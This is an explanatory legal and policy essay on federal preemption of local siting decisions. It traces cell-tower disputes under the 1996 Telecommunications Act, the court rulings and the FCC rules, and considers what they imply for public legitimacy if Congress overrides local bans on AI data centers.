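# Federal override of local siting decisions: what telecom fights show about public consent to AI infrastructure

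## What do federal preemption, local siting power and public legitimacy mean?

In the United States, towns and counties decide most questions about what may stand on private land. They use zoning maps, hearings and permits to decide whether a landfill, a cell tower or a wind farm can go up in a particular place. Planners use the term "siting" for the decision whether, where and on what conditions to build. Congress can take some or all of that decision away through preemption, which is the displacement of state or local law by the law of a higher level of government. The everyday word for this is "override". Congress has preempted parts of local siting power over cell towers since 1996, and it has gone further for some energy and nuclear facilities.

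Data centers, which are buildings full of computer servers, may be the next target of federal preemption. The largest train and run AI models and can draw as much power as a city. State and local governments typically have jurisdiction over where data centers are built, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), and many towns have used that power to refuse them. The law firm Bracewell (2026) reports that experts told Bloomberg Law in June that Washington could try to preempt the local bans, with earlier fights over gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as precedent. Whether preemption would sacrifice public consent for infrastructure depends on what the override takes away and on what "consent" can mean when a town refuses and Congress insists.

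### Where local siting power comes from

Towns get their siting power from the states, not from the federal Constitution. States hold the general authority to regulate for health, safety and welfare, known as the police power, and delegate part of it to municipalities. Ashira Ostrow, a law professor, traces the history in *Process Preemption in Federal Siting Regimes* (2011). New York City adopted a comprehensive zoning ordinance in 1916. In 1922 a committee set up by Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, issued a model law, the Standard State Zoning Enabling Act, for states that wanted to authorize their towns to zone. The Supreme Court upheld zoning in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Co.* in 1926, and by 1930 thirty-five states had passed enabling acts.

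A state can usually take back powers it has delegated to local governments, though some state constitutions give cities stronger protection. West Virginia recently barred its counties and municipalities from limiting data centers "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. So a town can lose its say over a data center without any federal action.

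The case for leaving siting to towns is mostly practical. Land does not move, the neighbors bear the noise and the view, and local officials know the place and answer to its residents. The case against is that these officials answer only to those residents. Someone who would get better phone service from a tower, or a home in a new development, often lives elsewhere and has no vote in the town that turns it down. If every town decides this way, nobody hosts the facility and everyone goes without. Ostrow takes this seriously as a failure of local democracy, and it means a town's refusal can't simply be treated as the public's refusal.

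### How federal law displaces state and local law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, judges must apply valid federal law over any state law that conflicts with it, and they treat town ordinances the same way. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress, set out how the Supreme Court sorts the cases:

- Express preemption: Congress writes the displacement into the statute, as it did in the federal pension law, which displaces state laws that relate to most private employers' benefit plans.
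- Field preemption: federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for state rules, as with nuclear safety.
- Conflict preemption: nobody could obey both laws at once, or the state law stands in the way of what Congress set out to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Court threw out a state-law claim over a car without an airbag, because federal regulators had meant to leave carmakers a choice of restraints.

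Field and conflict preemption are both forms of implied preemption, which judges infer from a statute's structure and purpose. They can apply even when the statute has an express preemption clause. In *Geier*, the clause did not cover the claim, but the claim was still preempted.

Zoning is among the most traditional uses of the police power, which should give towns some protection from preemption. The Supreme Court has long said that judges should not read a federal statute to displace the states' historic police powers unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest purpose". But the Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and Adkins and colleagues cite a series of cases that ignore it. In 2016 the Court suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause, and federal appeals courts have since disagreed about how broadly to read that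 decision. A vague federal law on data centers would therefore lead to years of argument over whether it overrides local zoning, which plain wording would probably prevent.

Congress may displace state law, but it may not order state legislators or executive officials to act, or to refrain from acting, in certain ways. Legis1 describes this limit as the anti-commandeering doctrine in its summary of a September 2026 Congressional Research Service report on data centers. The leading case came out of a siting dispute. In 1985 Congress required any state without a way to dispose of its own low-level radioactive waste by 1993 to take ownership of the waste and liability for the damage it caused. New York picked five possible sites, met fierce opposition at every one, and sued. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down the ownership rule but left the law's financial rewards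 and penalties in place.

The Court extended the doctrine in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), holding that Congress may not forbid a state legislature to pass a law, just as it may not order it to pass one. A valid preemption provision must regulate private parties. For data centers, this limits how Congress can write a law more than its power to override local decisions. Congress could not order a state legislature to rezone farmland for servers, but it could try to give developers a federal right to build under stated conditions, which would override conflicting local law. It could also try to attach conditions to federal money, as long as they were not coercive.

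### Three degrees of override

Federal overrides vary widely in how much power they leave to local governments. The mildest kind leaves the decision to the local government but limits how, how quickly and on what grounds it can refuse. Ostrow coined the term "process preemption" for this. Her model is the 1996 telecommunications law, under which a local board must decide within a reasonable time, put any refusal in writing, support it with substantial evidence and be ready to defend it in federal court. Legally, this is a kind of conflict preemption, in which the local decision stands unless it conflicts with the federal standards.

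A stronger form is the federal backstop, in which the state decides first and a federal agency steps in if the state fails to act or to meet federal terms. Several environmental statutes work roughly this way. A state keeps control of its program as long as the program is adequate, and federal regulators take over if it isn't. In 2005 Congress applied the idea to siting by letting the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission permit certain power lines after a state had withheld approval.

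Full federal control removes the state and local decision altogether. Also since 2005, a federal statute has given the same commission "exclusive authority to approve or deny" the siting of liquefied natural gas terminals. The First Circuit applied that statute in *Weaver's Cove Energy, LLC v. Rhode Island Coastal Resources, et al* (2009). The commission must still consult states on safety and the environment, and states keep some powers under other federal statutes.

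Ostrow argues for process preemption, at the mild end of this range. She writes that full federal control fails because "local opposition, in contrast to local authority, cannot be preempted", and that complete delegation fails because no town volunteers. Process preemption makes local officials weigh national needs, and she expects its hearings, deadlines and written reasons to make the outcome easier to accept. Her evidence that it gets facilities built is much stronger than her evidence that residents accept them. By the wireless industry's count, the number of cell towers rose from under 20,000 in 1995 to over 250,000 in 2010, though rapidly growing demand for mobile phones accounts for part of that increase. For acceptance, she relies on general research about fair procedure and does not measure how residents near those towers felt. She also concedes that cell towers and radioactive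 waste sites are fundamentally different, and that process preemption alone would probably not overcome opposition to a central waste repository. It is not obvious whether a large data center is more like a tower or a repository in this respect.

A developer who needs a town's permission normally has to offer compensation, a smaller project or a changed design in return. Even the mild form of federal preemption weakens the town's power to refuse, so the developer can offer less. Ostrow describes this as a subsidy to the favored land use, and the neighbors bear part of the burden.

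### What legitimacy means

In siting disputes, legitimacy is the public's acceptance, even among those who lose, that a decision-maker has the right to decide. Political scientists have mostly studied its sources in the European Union, another system in which a higher level of government displaces the law of the levels below. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) sets out the usual scheme. Fritz Scharpf distinguished in 1999 between input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation and representation in making the rules, and output legitimacy, which comes from how well the rules solve problems. Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the people running the process are accountable, whether outsiders can see what they are doing, and whether affected groups get a hearing.

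When a county board decides on a data center application, input legitimacy depends on whether residents elected the board and could influence it. Throughput legitimacy depends on notice, an open hearing and honest reasons. Output legitimacy depends on how the data center, once running, affects electric bills, tax receipts and the national supply of computing. Process preemption plausibly raises throughput legitimacy, because the board has to explain its decision. It lowers local input legitimacy, because some objections no longer count, however many residents share them. Full federal control moves input to Congress, which voters also elect, but this provides only limited legitimacy for a town of ten thousand people.

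Theories disagree about whether a better process can make up for losing a say in the decision. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that it mostly cannot. Good results may compensate for weak participation, or the reverse, but good procedure cannot repair a failure of either, while bad procedure can spoil both. The American psychologist Tom Tyler is more hopeful. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he drew on interviews with Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and the courts, and found that their view of an authority's legitimacy depended more on whether it had treated them fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted. Researchers use "procedural fairness" to mean this judgment that one was heard and that the decision was impartial, whatever its outcome. Ostrow relies on findings of this kind. But Tyler's result may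 not apply to residents whose town loses a power it used to hold, because someone like a driver contesting a ticket never had the power to decide the case.

A decision is legitimate when people accept who made it and how, even if they dislike the result. Plenty of people dislike a tax or a newly elected governor without doubting the legislature's right to pass the tax or the voters' right to choose the governor. Likewise, a data center that most of the neighbors oppose can still be legitimate, and one that they welcome can lack legitimacy if nobody trusts the process that approved it.

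A decision can be legally valid and still lack public legitimacy. Congress designated Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the national repository for high-level nuclear waste in 1987 and formally approved the site in 2002. The land was federal, and Congress's authority was hardly in doubt. Nevada kept fighting the project anyway, and in 2009, after billions of dollars of study and construction, the Energy Department declared the site unworkable.

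### What would count as evidence

A gain or loss in legitimacy has to show up in what people do or say. Six kinds of evidence bear on it, but all are imperfect.

- Compliance. Local officials may process applications on the federal terms, or they may stall and make developers sue for every permit. Obedience under threat of legal fees looks much like acceptance from the outside, so compliance means more where the threat is weak.
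- Litigation. Fewer suits over time suggest that people have come to live with the rules. A burst of suits just after a new law may show only that its wording is unclear, which is how Ostrow explains much of the early litigation over written refusals of cell towers.
- Repeal or defeat of the override. This is strong evidence when it happens, because the losers are attacking the rule and not just one project. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (2026) would forbid federal agencies to override local siting of data centers on non-federal land. It went to committee on introduction in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10119 (119th)* (2026), and a bill in committee shows little by itself.
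- Election results. Voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, as Giella (2026), in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*, reports. With no federal override yet in force, that vote is a baseline and cannot show an override's effect. It also measures the popularity of data centers more than anyone's right to decide about them.
- Surveys. These come closest to the definition, provided the questions separate "do you want this project?" from "did these people have the right to approve it?" Most polls ask only the former.
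- Displacement. When a law closes off one ground of objection, opponents may take up another, or carry the fight to a different forum. That suggests they do not regard the matter as settled. Some of it is normal, though. The economist William Fischel, whom Ostrow quotes, describes opponents of ordinary housing subdivisions moving from the zoning board to wetlands rules, historic districts and finally ballot initiatives, with no federal override in sight.

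All six need to be compared with what happens under purely local rules, so that only the legitimacy lost because of the override is counted. Towns fight over facilities under local rules too, and a refusal can also reduce legitimacy among the people who wanted the project.

Court victories are the easiest record to count, but they are a poor measure of public acceptance. Judges decide whether a refusal met the terms of a statute, so a board can lose because it gave no written reasons, regardless of whether residents accept the tower. The cases are also a skewed sample because they exclude towns that give in quietly and disputes that the parties settled early. Federal judges also hold office for life, which insulates them from local politics. Ostrow counts this as an advantage because it lets them take a national view, but it also makes their rulings a poor gauge of local feeling.

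A current case in Trenton, Ohio, shows the gap between legal power and public legitimacy. In November, about 80 percent of voters approved a ban on data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts. The developer Prologis, which is building a data center planned for 250 megawatts, sued the city in federal court on November 12, Giella reports, arguing that the ban cannot lawfully apply to a project that already has its permits. A ruling for Prologis would establish that those permits survive the vote, but the same voters would still elect the next city council.

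## What may a town refuse under the 1996 telecommunications law, and who has won in court?

A town may still refuse a cell tower because it would spoil a view, lower nearby home values or stand too close to a historic district, but not because residents fear the radiation. It also may not restrict towers so much that a wireless carrier cannot serve the area. Towns have won several of the leading appeals over which objections they can act on. Carriers have done best when a town missed a deadline or failed to put its reasons in writing.

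### How Congress came to leave zoning local

In the early 1990s, carriers were planning new digital networks called Personal Communications Services (PCS). Jalloh (1997) explains in *Local Tower Siting Preemption* that such a network needed about four times as many antennas and towers as the older cellular system to cover the same area, and that moving an antenna by a few feet could disrupt coverage. Carriers needed town approval for the sites. Some zoning boards required clear ground around each tower in case debris fell, and some set their own limits on radiofrequency (RF) emissions, the energy that antennas give off. These rules varied from town to town, and the industry complained that they kept it out of new markets.

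In December 1994 the carriers' trade association petitioned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the airwaves, to preempt all state and local rules on tower siting. The FCC had already limited how towns could regulate satellite dishes, with mixed results. It did not want to hear every zoning complaint in the country, so it told dish owners to go to court first and to come to the agency only if they lost. In 1993 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that the FCC could not review a federal court's decision. Jalloh infers that the agency could then avoid a nationwide review of local ordinances only by preempting all of them.

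Congress took up siting while the FCC's proceeding was still open. The House bill would have given the agency 180 days to issue national siting rules, after a committee of state and local governments, public safety agencies and carriers had tried to agree on a draft. The Senate bill had nothing on siting. The members of both chambers who negotiated the final text dropped the House plan. They wrote in their 1996 conference report that the new law "prevents Commission preemption" of local land use decisions and that the FCC should end its pending proceeding. The courts would hear nearly all disputes, with an exception for RF emissions, for which the FCC would set a national standard.

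The industry did not get its main request, but it gained limits on local power that it could enforce in court and a single RF standard in place of many local ones. Justice Stephen Breyer later wrote that Congress had considered one national siting policy and chosen a system of federal and local cooperation instead.

### Equal treatment and reasonable time

Section 332(c)(7) of the federal communications statute leaves decisions about placing, building and modifying wireless facilities to state and local governments, but lists what those governments may not do.

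Towns may not "unreasonably discriminate" among carriers that offer equivalent services. The conference report limits this to carriers that compete directly, and it leaves towns free to treat two towers differently if they raise different visual or safety concerns. A town that allows a tower in a commercial district, for example, does not have to allow a competitor's 50-foot tower in a residential one. A carrier therefore has to show that a rival got permission for a similar facility in a similar location. In a 2005 case from Wellington, Florida, the company could not do this, and the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, rejected its claim. The court returned to that case in *T-Mobile South, LLC v. City of Roswell, Georgia* (2026) and observed that a carrier needs at least two zoning decisions to show unequal treatment.

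A town must also act on an application within a reasonable time. The conferees took this to mean the usual time for that kind of zoning case, including hearings, and wrote that they did not intend "preferential treatment" for the wireless industry. The FCC has imposed fixed deadlines, known as shot clocks, since 2009. Delay could lose a city its case even before then. *Federal Cell Tower Zoning* (Pestle, 2011), an article by a lawyer who represents municipalities, describes a 2005 case from Chattanooga, Tennessee. The city held seven applications so that the company could bring them into line with a recent change to the city's ordinance. The company sued, and a federal court ordered the city to approve all seven as filed because it had taken too long.

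State deadlines can be stricter than the federal law. Virginia gives its localities 150 days and treats an application as approved if they miss the deadline. Culpeper County missed it on a 195-foot tower. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and four other states, upheld the permit for that reason and did not rule on the county's objections, according to Wireless Estimator's *Cell tower legal showdown*.

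### Written reasons, substantial evidence and RF emissions

A town must refuse in writing, and its refusal must rest on "substantial evidence contained in a written record". Courts long disagreed about how much the town had to write. The Fourth Circuit thought it enough that the city of Virginia Beach had stamped the word "denied" on a letter describing the application. But in *T-Mobile South v. City of Roswell* (2015), decided 6–3 according to Constitutional Law Reporter, the Supreme Court required towns to give their reasons in writing, clearly enough for a judge to review them. A town can put its reasons in a separate document, such as the minutes of the meeting, but it must issue them "essentially contemporaneously" with the refusal, according to the law firm Wiley (2015).

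Small towns can easily break this rule by handling a tower application like any other. In a Texas case on the legal site FindLaw, the tower company Vertical Bridge asked whether it would get a letter explaining the council's denial. The town replied that there was no written decision and that the minutes would be available once approved. The council approved them three weeks after the vote, and the company sued 29 days later. Pestle advises councils to hold the hearing at one meeting, have staff draft a written decision, and adopt it at the next.

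The evidence standard favors towns. The evidence for a refusal need only be substantial, which judges define as more than a scintilla but less than a preponderance. Judges must uphold a refusal that meets this standard even if they would have decided the other way. Pestle lists grounds that courts have accepted, including appearance, property values, safety, environmental damage and the effect of a commercial operation on a residential neighborhood. Local and state law must also allow the objection. One federal court overturned a refusal based on appearance, a ground the 1996 law permits, because the state did not let municipalities consider the appearance of utility equipment in public rights-of-way.

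Ordinary residents won their strongest court victory in *AT&T Wireless PCS v. City Council of Virginia Beach* (1998). Carriers wanted to put two 135-foot towers on church land in a wooded residential neighborhood. Residents petitioned against the towers, and the council unanimously refused permission despite the carriers' expert testimony. The Fourth Circuit upheld the refusal, reasoning that elected officials may give weight to their constituents' views and that a carrier's "predictable barrage" of expert testimony did not oblige the council to approve the towers.

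Residents' objections did not hold up in Brevard County, Florida, where a company proposed a 120-foot pole on another church property. Many residents called it an eyesore or objected to seeing it, and the county refused the permit on that basis alone. The district court and the Eleventh Circuit both found these complaints too general to count as substantial evidence. Wireless Estimator contrasts this case with one in Hampton, New Hampshire, where a company wanted a 150-foot pole. Local officials argued that 110 feet would be enough and raised specific concerns about views and house prices, and a federal judge found their evidence sufficient. He did not decide whether limiting the pole to the lower height would amount to a ban on service. The Brevard and Virginia Beach rulings are hard to reconcile. The Hampton ruling suggests that a town is safer relying on specific evidence than on a large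 number of objectors, but which appeals court covers the town also matters.

Whatever the evidence, towns may not regulate wireless facilities on the basis of the environmental effects of radio-frequency emissions if the facilities meet the FCC's limits. Courts count health effects among these environmental effects. The conferees meant to rule out reliance on emissions "directly or indirectly". Knox Planning's *Wireless Towers*, a handout from a Tennessee planning agency, tells local officials that radiation is solely the FCC's responsibility. A town may still check that a tower will comply with the federal limits.

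Pestle recommends that the chair open a hearing by announcing that nobody may testify about health effects, and stop anyone who tries. If people persist, he suggests warning them that such testimony makes approval more likely, because a judge who believes that radiation was the real reason for a refusal will usually order the town to grant the permit. This is sound legal advice, but it prevents some residents from raising the concern that brought them to the hearing.

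### When does refusing one tower amount to a ban?

Local regulation of wireless facilities may not "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" wireless service, a limit known as effective prohibition. A town that bans every tower plainly violates it. The regional appeals courts, or circuits, disagree about whether a town can violate it by turning down a single tower.

In the Virginia Beach case, the Fourth Circuit read the clause as covering general bans and policies, but not individual zoning decisions. Later panels of that court accepted that a single refusal might in principle violate the clause, though the carrier would have a heavy burden. The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, took a middle position in *Town of Amherst v. Omnipoint* (1999). Omnipoint wanted four 190-foot towers in a New Hampshire town, and after the town refused, a district judge ordered it to issue the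 permits. The appeals court reversed, holding that a carrier could win over an individual refusal only by showing that further reasonable efforts to find another solution were almost certain to fail. Omnipoint had not shown that a different design, perhaps with more and shorter towers, was impossible.

In *Sprint Spectrum v. Willoth* (1999), the Second Circuit held that a town may not refuse a facility that is the least intrusive means of closing a significant gap in coverage. This became the usual test. Sprint had applied for three 150-foot towers in the town of Ontario, New York, and it lost because it had not shown that it needed all three at that height. A few small dead spots do not count as a significant gap, so a carrier has to map its coverage to show that the gap is large enough, then compare its proposal with other sites, heights and designs.

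The courts that adopted this test disagreed about whose gap in service counts. In *APT Pittsburgh v. Penn Township* (1999), the Third Circuit judged the gap from the phone user's side, so a carrier had to show that no other company already served the area. This rule protects towns from a separate tower for every competitor, but it also lets the first carrier to arrive keep out the rest. The Ninth Circuit rejected that rule in *MetroPCS v. San Francisco* (2005). The city's Board of Supervisors had refused to let MetroPCS mount antennas on a parking garage on Geary Boulevard, partly because other carriers already covered the neighborhood. The court upheld the board's written decision and evidence, but held that a gap in MetroPCS's own service could count and sent that question back for trial.

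The circuits also disagreed about how hard a carrier must look for alternatives. In the First and Seventh Circuits, a carrier had to show that its plan was the only feasible one. In the Second, Third, Sixth and Ninth, it had to show that its plan did the least damage to whatever the town was trying to protect, such as a view. A carrier could sometimes meet the second standard even when other sites would work, by showing that a tower at those sites would look worse. In 2015, the Third Circuit found that Paramus, New Jersey, had effectively prohibited service by refusing a single monopole that would have filled a significant gap in coverage.

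In May 2026, the Eleventh Circuit rejected this approach. *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Significant Gap Test for Individual Permit Denials*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Donelson, counts seven circuits on the other side. The court began with the clause's limit on "the regulation of" siting. Dictionaries from the period define regulating as controlling by rule. On that reading, refusing one permit applies a rule but is not itself a rule. Where the same section requires written reasons, Congress used "decision" instead, and the judges presumed that it meant something different by each word.

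They also made the practical argument that refusing one site does not prevent service, because the carrier might still build at another. Only the town's rules could close off every site, so a carrier must challenge those rules, which need not be written down. A carrier that has been refused at several sites, and can show that the town would refuse others too, may have a case that the town has an unwritten ban.

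T-Mobile, the carrier in the case, objected that the law lets a company sue over "any final action", which would seem to include a refusal. The court replied that a refusal can be unlawful because it applies an unlawful rule. T-Mobile also warned that a town could write a vague ordinance, give its board complete discretion and refuse towers indefinitely. The court answered that companies can still challenge unwritten rules, and that Congress can change the statute if it dislikes the result. *The Roswell Loophole*, a critique published the following month by the International Center for Law & Economics, defends the older test because it tied the town's liability to actual coverage, whatever the town called its decision.

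The legislative history does not settle this. The conferees wrote in their report that they wanted no "bans or policies that have the effect of banning" wireless service, which seems to support the Eleventh Circuit's reading. But they also wrote that local "actions" may not have that effect, and refusing a permit is an action. The Eleventh Circuit makes a good point about the two different words, and the earlier courts had hardly explained how they got their test from the text. Its reading puts a heavy burden on carriers, though, because they may have to lose several applications before they have a case, and each one can take years.

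Congress is considering changes to section 332(c)(7), but they would not clearly undo the ruling. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's report *American Broadband Deployment Act of 2025* (2026), from the month before the decision, describes a bill that would add deadlines and extend the clause to the "improvement, or enhancement" of service, but would keep the words "the regulation of".

### Section 253 and the town as landowner

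The 1996 law's second provision on local barriers, section 253 of Title 47 of the U.S. Code, covers both wired and wireless service. It bars state and local legal requirements that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" any entity's ability to provide telecommunications service. It makes exceptions for state rules on matters such as public safety and consumer protection, and for local management of public rights-of-way, the streets and verges where companies lay cables and put up poles. Carriers have mostly used section 332(c)(7) to fight individual refusals and section 253 to attack whole ordinances, though the line between them is disputed. Section 253 lets the FCC preempt local requirements, but it does not expressly give companies a right to sue.

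For several years, section 253 gave West Coast carriers a strong basis for challenging local requirements. In a 2001 case involving the city of Auburn, Washington, the Ninth Circuit called the section's preemption of local franchise requirements "virtually absolute", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *9th Circuit Court of Appeals Reverses Auburn Case* (2008). The court had read the phrase "may ... have the effect of prohibiting" to mean that an ordinance was unlawful if it might possibly block service, as almost any permit requirement might.

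Sprint used this reading against San Diego County, which had adopted an ordinance on wireless facilities in 2003. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed with Sprint in 2007, but a larger panel rejected that reading in *Sprint Telephony PCS v. County of San Diego* (2008). The court held that a carrier must show that an ordinance actually or effectively prohibits service, not merely that it might. It applied the same standard under sections 253 and 332(c)(7). The county's requirements, such as those on camouflage and visual impact, survived because nothing on their face stopped Sprint from providing service. Writing for city planners in *Important Court Decision Restores Local Govt. Control on Zoning for Wireless*, Smith (2008) welcomed the decision as clarification for local governments after five years of litigation.

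A town has more freedom when a carrier wants to use the town's own land. Huntington Beach, California's charter required a public vote before the city could lease park land for substantial construction. Omnipoint wanted antennas in two city parks, and the Ninth Circuit held in 2013 that the vote was not part of the city's land use process, so the limits in section 332(c)(7) did not apply to it. *Courts Continue to Strictly Interpret the Preemptive Scope of Tower Siting Rules*, from the law firm Kelley Drye, presents the case as an example of how towns can avoid federal preemption. Streets are a harder case. *Property Rights, Federalism, and the Public Rights-of-way*, a law review article, argues that analysts often treat a town's control of its streets purely as regulation and forget that it is also control of property.

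### What a judge can order

A carrier has 30 days after a refusal to sue in state or federal court, and the court must hear the case quickly. If the carrier wins, it often asks the judge to order the permit "as applied for", and Pestle reports that judges have frequently agreed. The town then loses any chance to move the tower, lower it or require trees around it. He noted in 2011 that judges had become somewhat more willing to send cases back for a new local decision, the traditional remedy in zoning cases.

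The Supreme Court decided in *City of Rancho Palos Verdes v. Abrams* (2005) that carriers cannot collect damages. Mark Abrams had permission for an amateur radio antenna at his home in California and began to use it for a commercial service. The city refused him a commercial permit. A district judge ordered the city to grant it but denied his claim for damages under the general civil rights statute, which also lets winners recover their lawyers' fees. The Supreme Court agreed with that judge. It reasoned that Congress had given applicants a quick and limited remedy in the 1996 law, and that they should not be able to bypass those limits by suing under another statute.

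The ruling matters for small towns because a damages award plus a carrier's legal bill could have made it reckless for them to refuse any tower. After *Abrams*, a town that loses has to accept the tower and pay its own lawyers. That can still be expensive. Boyle (2025) warns in *Cell Tower Zoning Cases and the Federal Telecommunications Act*, a paper for Texas city attorneys, that these suits are unpredictable and take up much of a city's time and money.

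### One application, from filing to court order

In February 2010, T-Mobile applied to build a 108-foot tower, disguised as a pine tree, on 2.8 acres of vacant residential land in Roswell, a suburb of Atlanta. The city's ordinance required a permit and listed nine factors for the council to consider. Planning staff recommended approval if T-Mobile would move the tower elsewhere on the site, fence it and plant pines.

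The council held a hearing in April. What residents say at this stage can help or damage the town's later case in court.

| What a resident argues | Can it support a refusal? |
| --- | --- |
| The tower would loom over particular houses, a scenic road or a historic district | Yes, especially with photographs or measurements |
| The tower would be an eyesore | Uncertain. Broad opposition helped Virginia Beach, but general complaints failed in Brevard County |
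| House prices would fall | Yes, if there is real evidence, such as an appraisal. A bare prediction is weak |
| A shorter tower or another site would do | Yes, and it also helps the town answer a claim of effective prohibition |
| Another carrier already covers the area | Of little use where judges look at the applicant's own coverage |
| The radiation would make people ill | No, if the tower meets the FCC's limits, and it may lead a judge to order the permit |

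Roswell's council passed a motion to refuse the tower on the grounds that it was too tall, would clash with its natural setting and would hurt the resale value of nearby homes. These are all permissible reasons, but the city's letter to T-Mobile gave none of them. It referred the company to the minutes, which were not available for 26 days, as RCR Wireless reported. T-Mobile then had four days to read them and decide whether to sue.

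T-Mobile sued, and a district judge ruled for it because the city had not issued a written decision with reasons. The Eleventh Circuit reversed in 2013. The Supreme Court reversed the Eleventh Circuit in 2015 because the city had not issued its reasons promptly. The Court did not order the city to grant a permit, and the case went back to the district court to deal with T-Mobile's other claims.

There the judge found that the city had substantial evidence for its refusal, so the residents' objections had been sufficient. But T-Mobile also argued that the refusal effectively prohibited service, and on that claim the judge found that the company had shown a significant gap in coverage and no less intrusive way to fill it. Because the evidence was six years old, she sent the application back to Roswell for a new decision, and the city refused it again in 2017.

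During the next court hearing, the FCC issued a ruling rejecting the significant gap test. T-Mobile asked the judge to stop the hearing and decide in its favor, but the court put the case on hold while other cities challenged the FCC's ruling, according to the Northern District of Georgia's *T-Mobile South, LLC v. City of Roswell, Georgia* (2023). The court eventually held a trial, found for T-Mobile and ordered the city to issue the permits.

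The Eleventh Circuit vacated that order in May 2026 because T-Mobile had challenged a refusal rather than a rule. The judges had raised this point themselves and asked for arguments on it. They sent the case back again so the parties could develop the facts under the new reading. T-Mobile had applied sixteen years earlier. Few applications take this long, but the case shows that a town can have acceptable reasons for a refusal and still spend years defending it.

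### Who wins more often?

There is no good count of how often carriers or towns win these cases, only impressions from lawyers and trade reporters. RCR Wireless' *Operators scoring in court on rejected towers apps* described a "plethora of industry wins" but also reported a defeat for Sprint in San Diego County. Wireless Estimator counted two wins for developers in three rulings, all from about the same week. Pestle, writing for the towns' side, judged that carriers had been most successful on procedure and that the courts had left most of the substance of local zoning alone. That fits the cases here, though it is one lawyer's reading.

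Virginia Beach, Amherst, the town of Ontario and San Diego County all won leading appeals, but those cases are famous because they made new law, and they are weak evidence of how ordinary cases end. Although the carrier lost in *Willoth*, the decision gave later carriers a test they could meet.

It is hard to decide what counts as a win. By May 2026, T-Mobile and the city had each won three of the main rulings in the Roswell case. A company gains less from an order that the town write a better denial letter than from an order that it issue a permit. A town that loses in court may also have delayed a tower for years, which could be all that its residents hoped for.

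Selection is a bigger problem, because approved and settled applications never reach a judge. When a town refuses, the carrier decides whether the site is worth a lawsuit, and it will tend to sue where its case is strong. That makes carriers look stronger in court decisions than they are. But towns with weak cases have good reason to settle before judgment, which removes some of the carriers' easiest wins from the record. Court decisions alone can't show which effect is larger. To find out, a researcher would have to follow a sample of applications from filing to outcome, including those that a town approved because it was afraid of being sued.

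## How did the federal limits tighten after 2009, and did they speed building?

Congress has added to the 1996 limits on local siting only once, in 2012. The FCC has done most of the tightening by interpreting phrases that Congress left vague, such as "reasonable period of time" and "effect of prohibiting". Between 2009 and 2020 it set deadlines, limited fees, barred moratoria and narrowed the objections a town could raise to changes on an existing tower. Cities challenged these steps in court and mostly lost. The rules probably made some antennas cheaper and quicker to approve, but the evidence that they caused a building boom is much weaker than the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, has claimed.

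### The first deadlines

In 2008 the carriers' trade association, CTIA, told the FCC that more than 3,300 siting applications were pending before local governments. About 760 had been waiting for over a year, and 180 for over three years. CTIA asked the agency to define the "reasonable" time that the 1996 law allows, and to treat applications as approved if local governments missed the deadline.

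The FCC granted the first request in November 2009. It gave towns 90 days to decide on adding an antenna to an existing structure (a collocation) and 150 days to decide on anything else, mainly new towers. A carrier could sue as soon as the deadline passed, and the judge would presume the delay was unreasonable. The town could still win by showing why the application needed more time. The FCC refused the second request, so an application that passed its deadline stayed undecided until the town or a judge acted on it.

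The same ruling also barred towns from refusing a carrier solely because a competitor already served the area, as some courts had allowed.

Arlington and San Antonio, Texas, argued that the FCC had no power to set these deadlines because Congress had left siting disputes to the courts. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court held that this applied even when the agency was interpreting the extent of its own authority. Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the 2024 decision overruling *Chevron*, dissented, arguing that judges should first decide for themselves whether Congress had given the agency that authority.

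### Changes to existing towers

The 2012 Spectrum Act reduced local authority further. Under section 6409(a), a town "may not deny, and shall approve" a request to modify an existing tower or base station if the change does not substantially alter its physical dimensions. The 1996 law limits a town's reasons for refusing, but section 6409(a) leaves it no power to refuse these requests, so the definition of a substantial change matters a great deal.

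The FCC defined a substantial change in October 2014. For most towers outside public streets, a company may increase the height by 10 percent, or by enough to add one more set of antennas within 20 feet of the nearest existing one, whichever is greater. A town that agreed to a 100-foot tower may therefore have to accept one of about 120 feet later. A change is also substantial if it involves digging outside the site, defeats the tower's "concealment elements", or breaks certain conditions of the original permit.

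The town has 60 days to act. If it misses the deadline, the request is deemed granted once the company gives written notice, and the company can build without going to court. If the town thinks the request did not qualify, the town has to sue.

Montgomery County, Maryland, and other local governments argued that the deemed-granted rule unconstitutionally forced them to carry out a federal program. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument in *Montgomery County v. FCC* (2015), reasoning that the rule required nothing of local officials because federal law approved an application if they failed to act. The court also accepted the FCC's definition of a substantial change.

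Towns and companies then argued about concealment. Many towns had approved a tower on condition that it stay out of sight, and they did not want a later extension to expose it. In 2020 the FCC ruled that a concealment element must make a tower look like something else, as the branches on a fake pine do. It treated a real row of trees in front of a tower as an ordinary permit condition, which could not stop a height increase that the rules allowed. In the agency's example, a town that had approved a tower because a tree line hid it could not prevent an extension that rose above the trees, since the company could hardly replace mature trees with taller ones.

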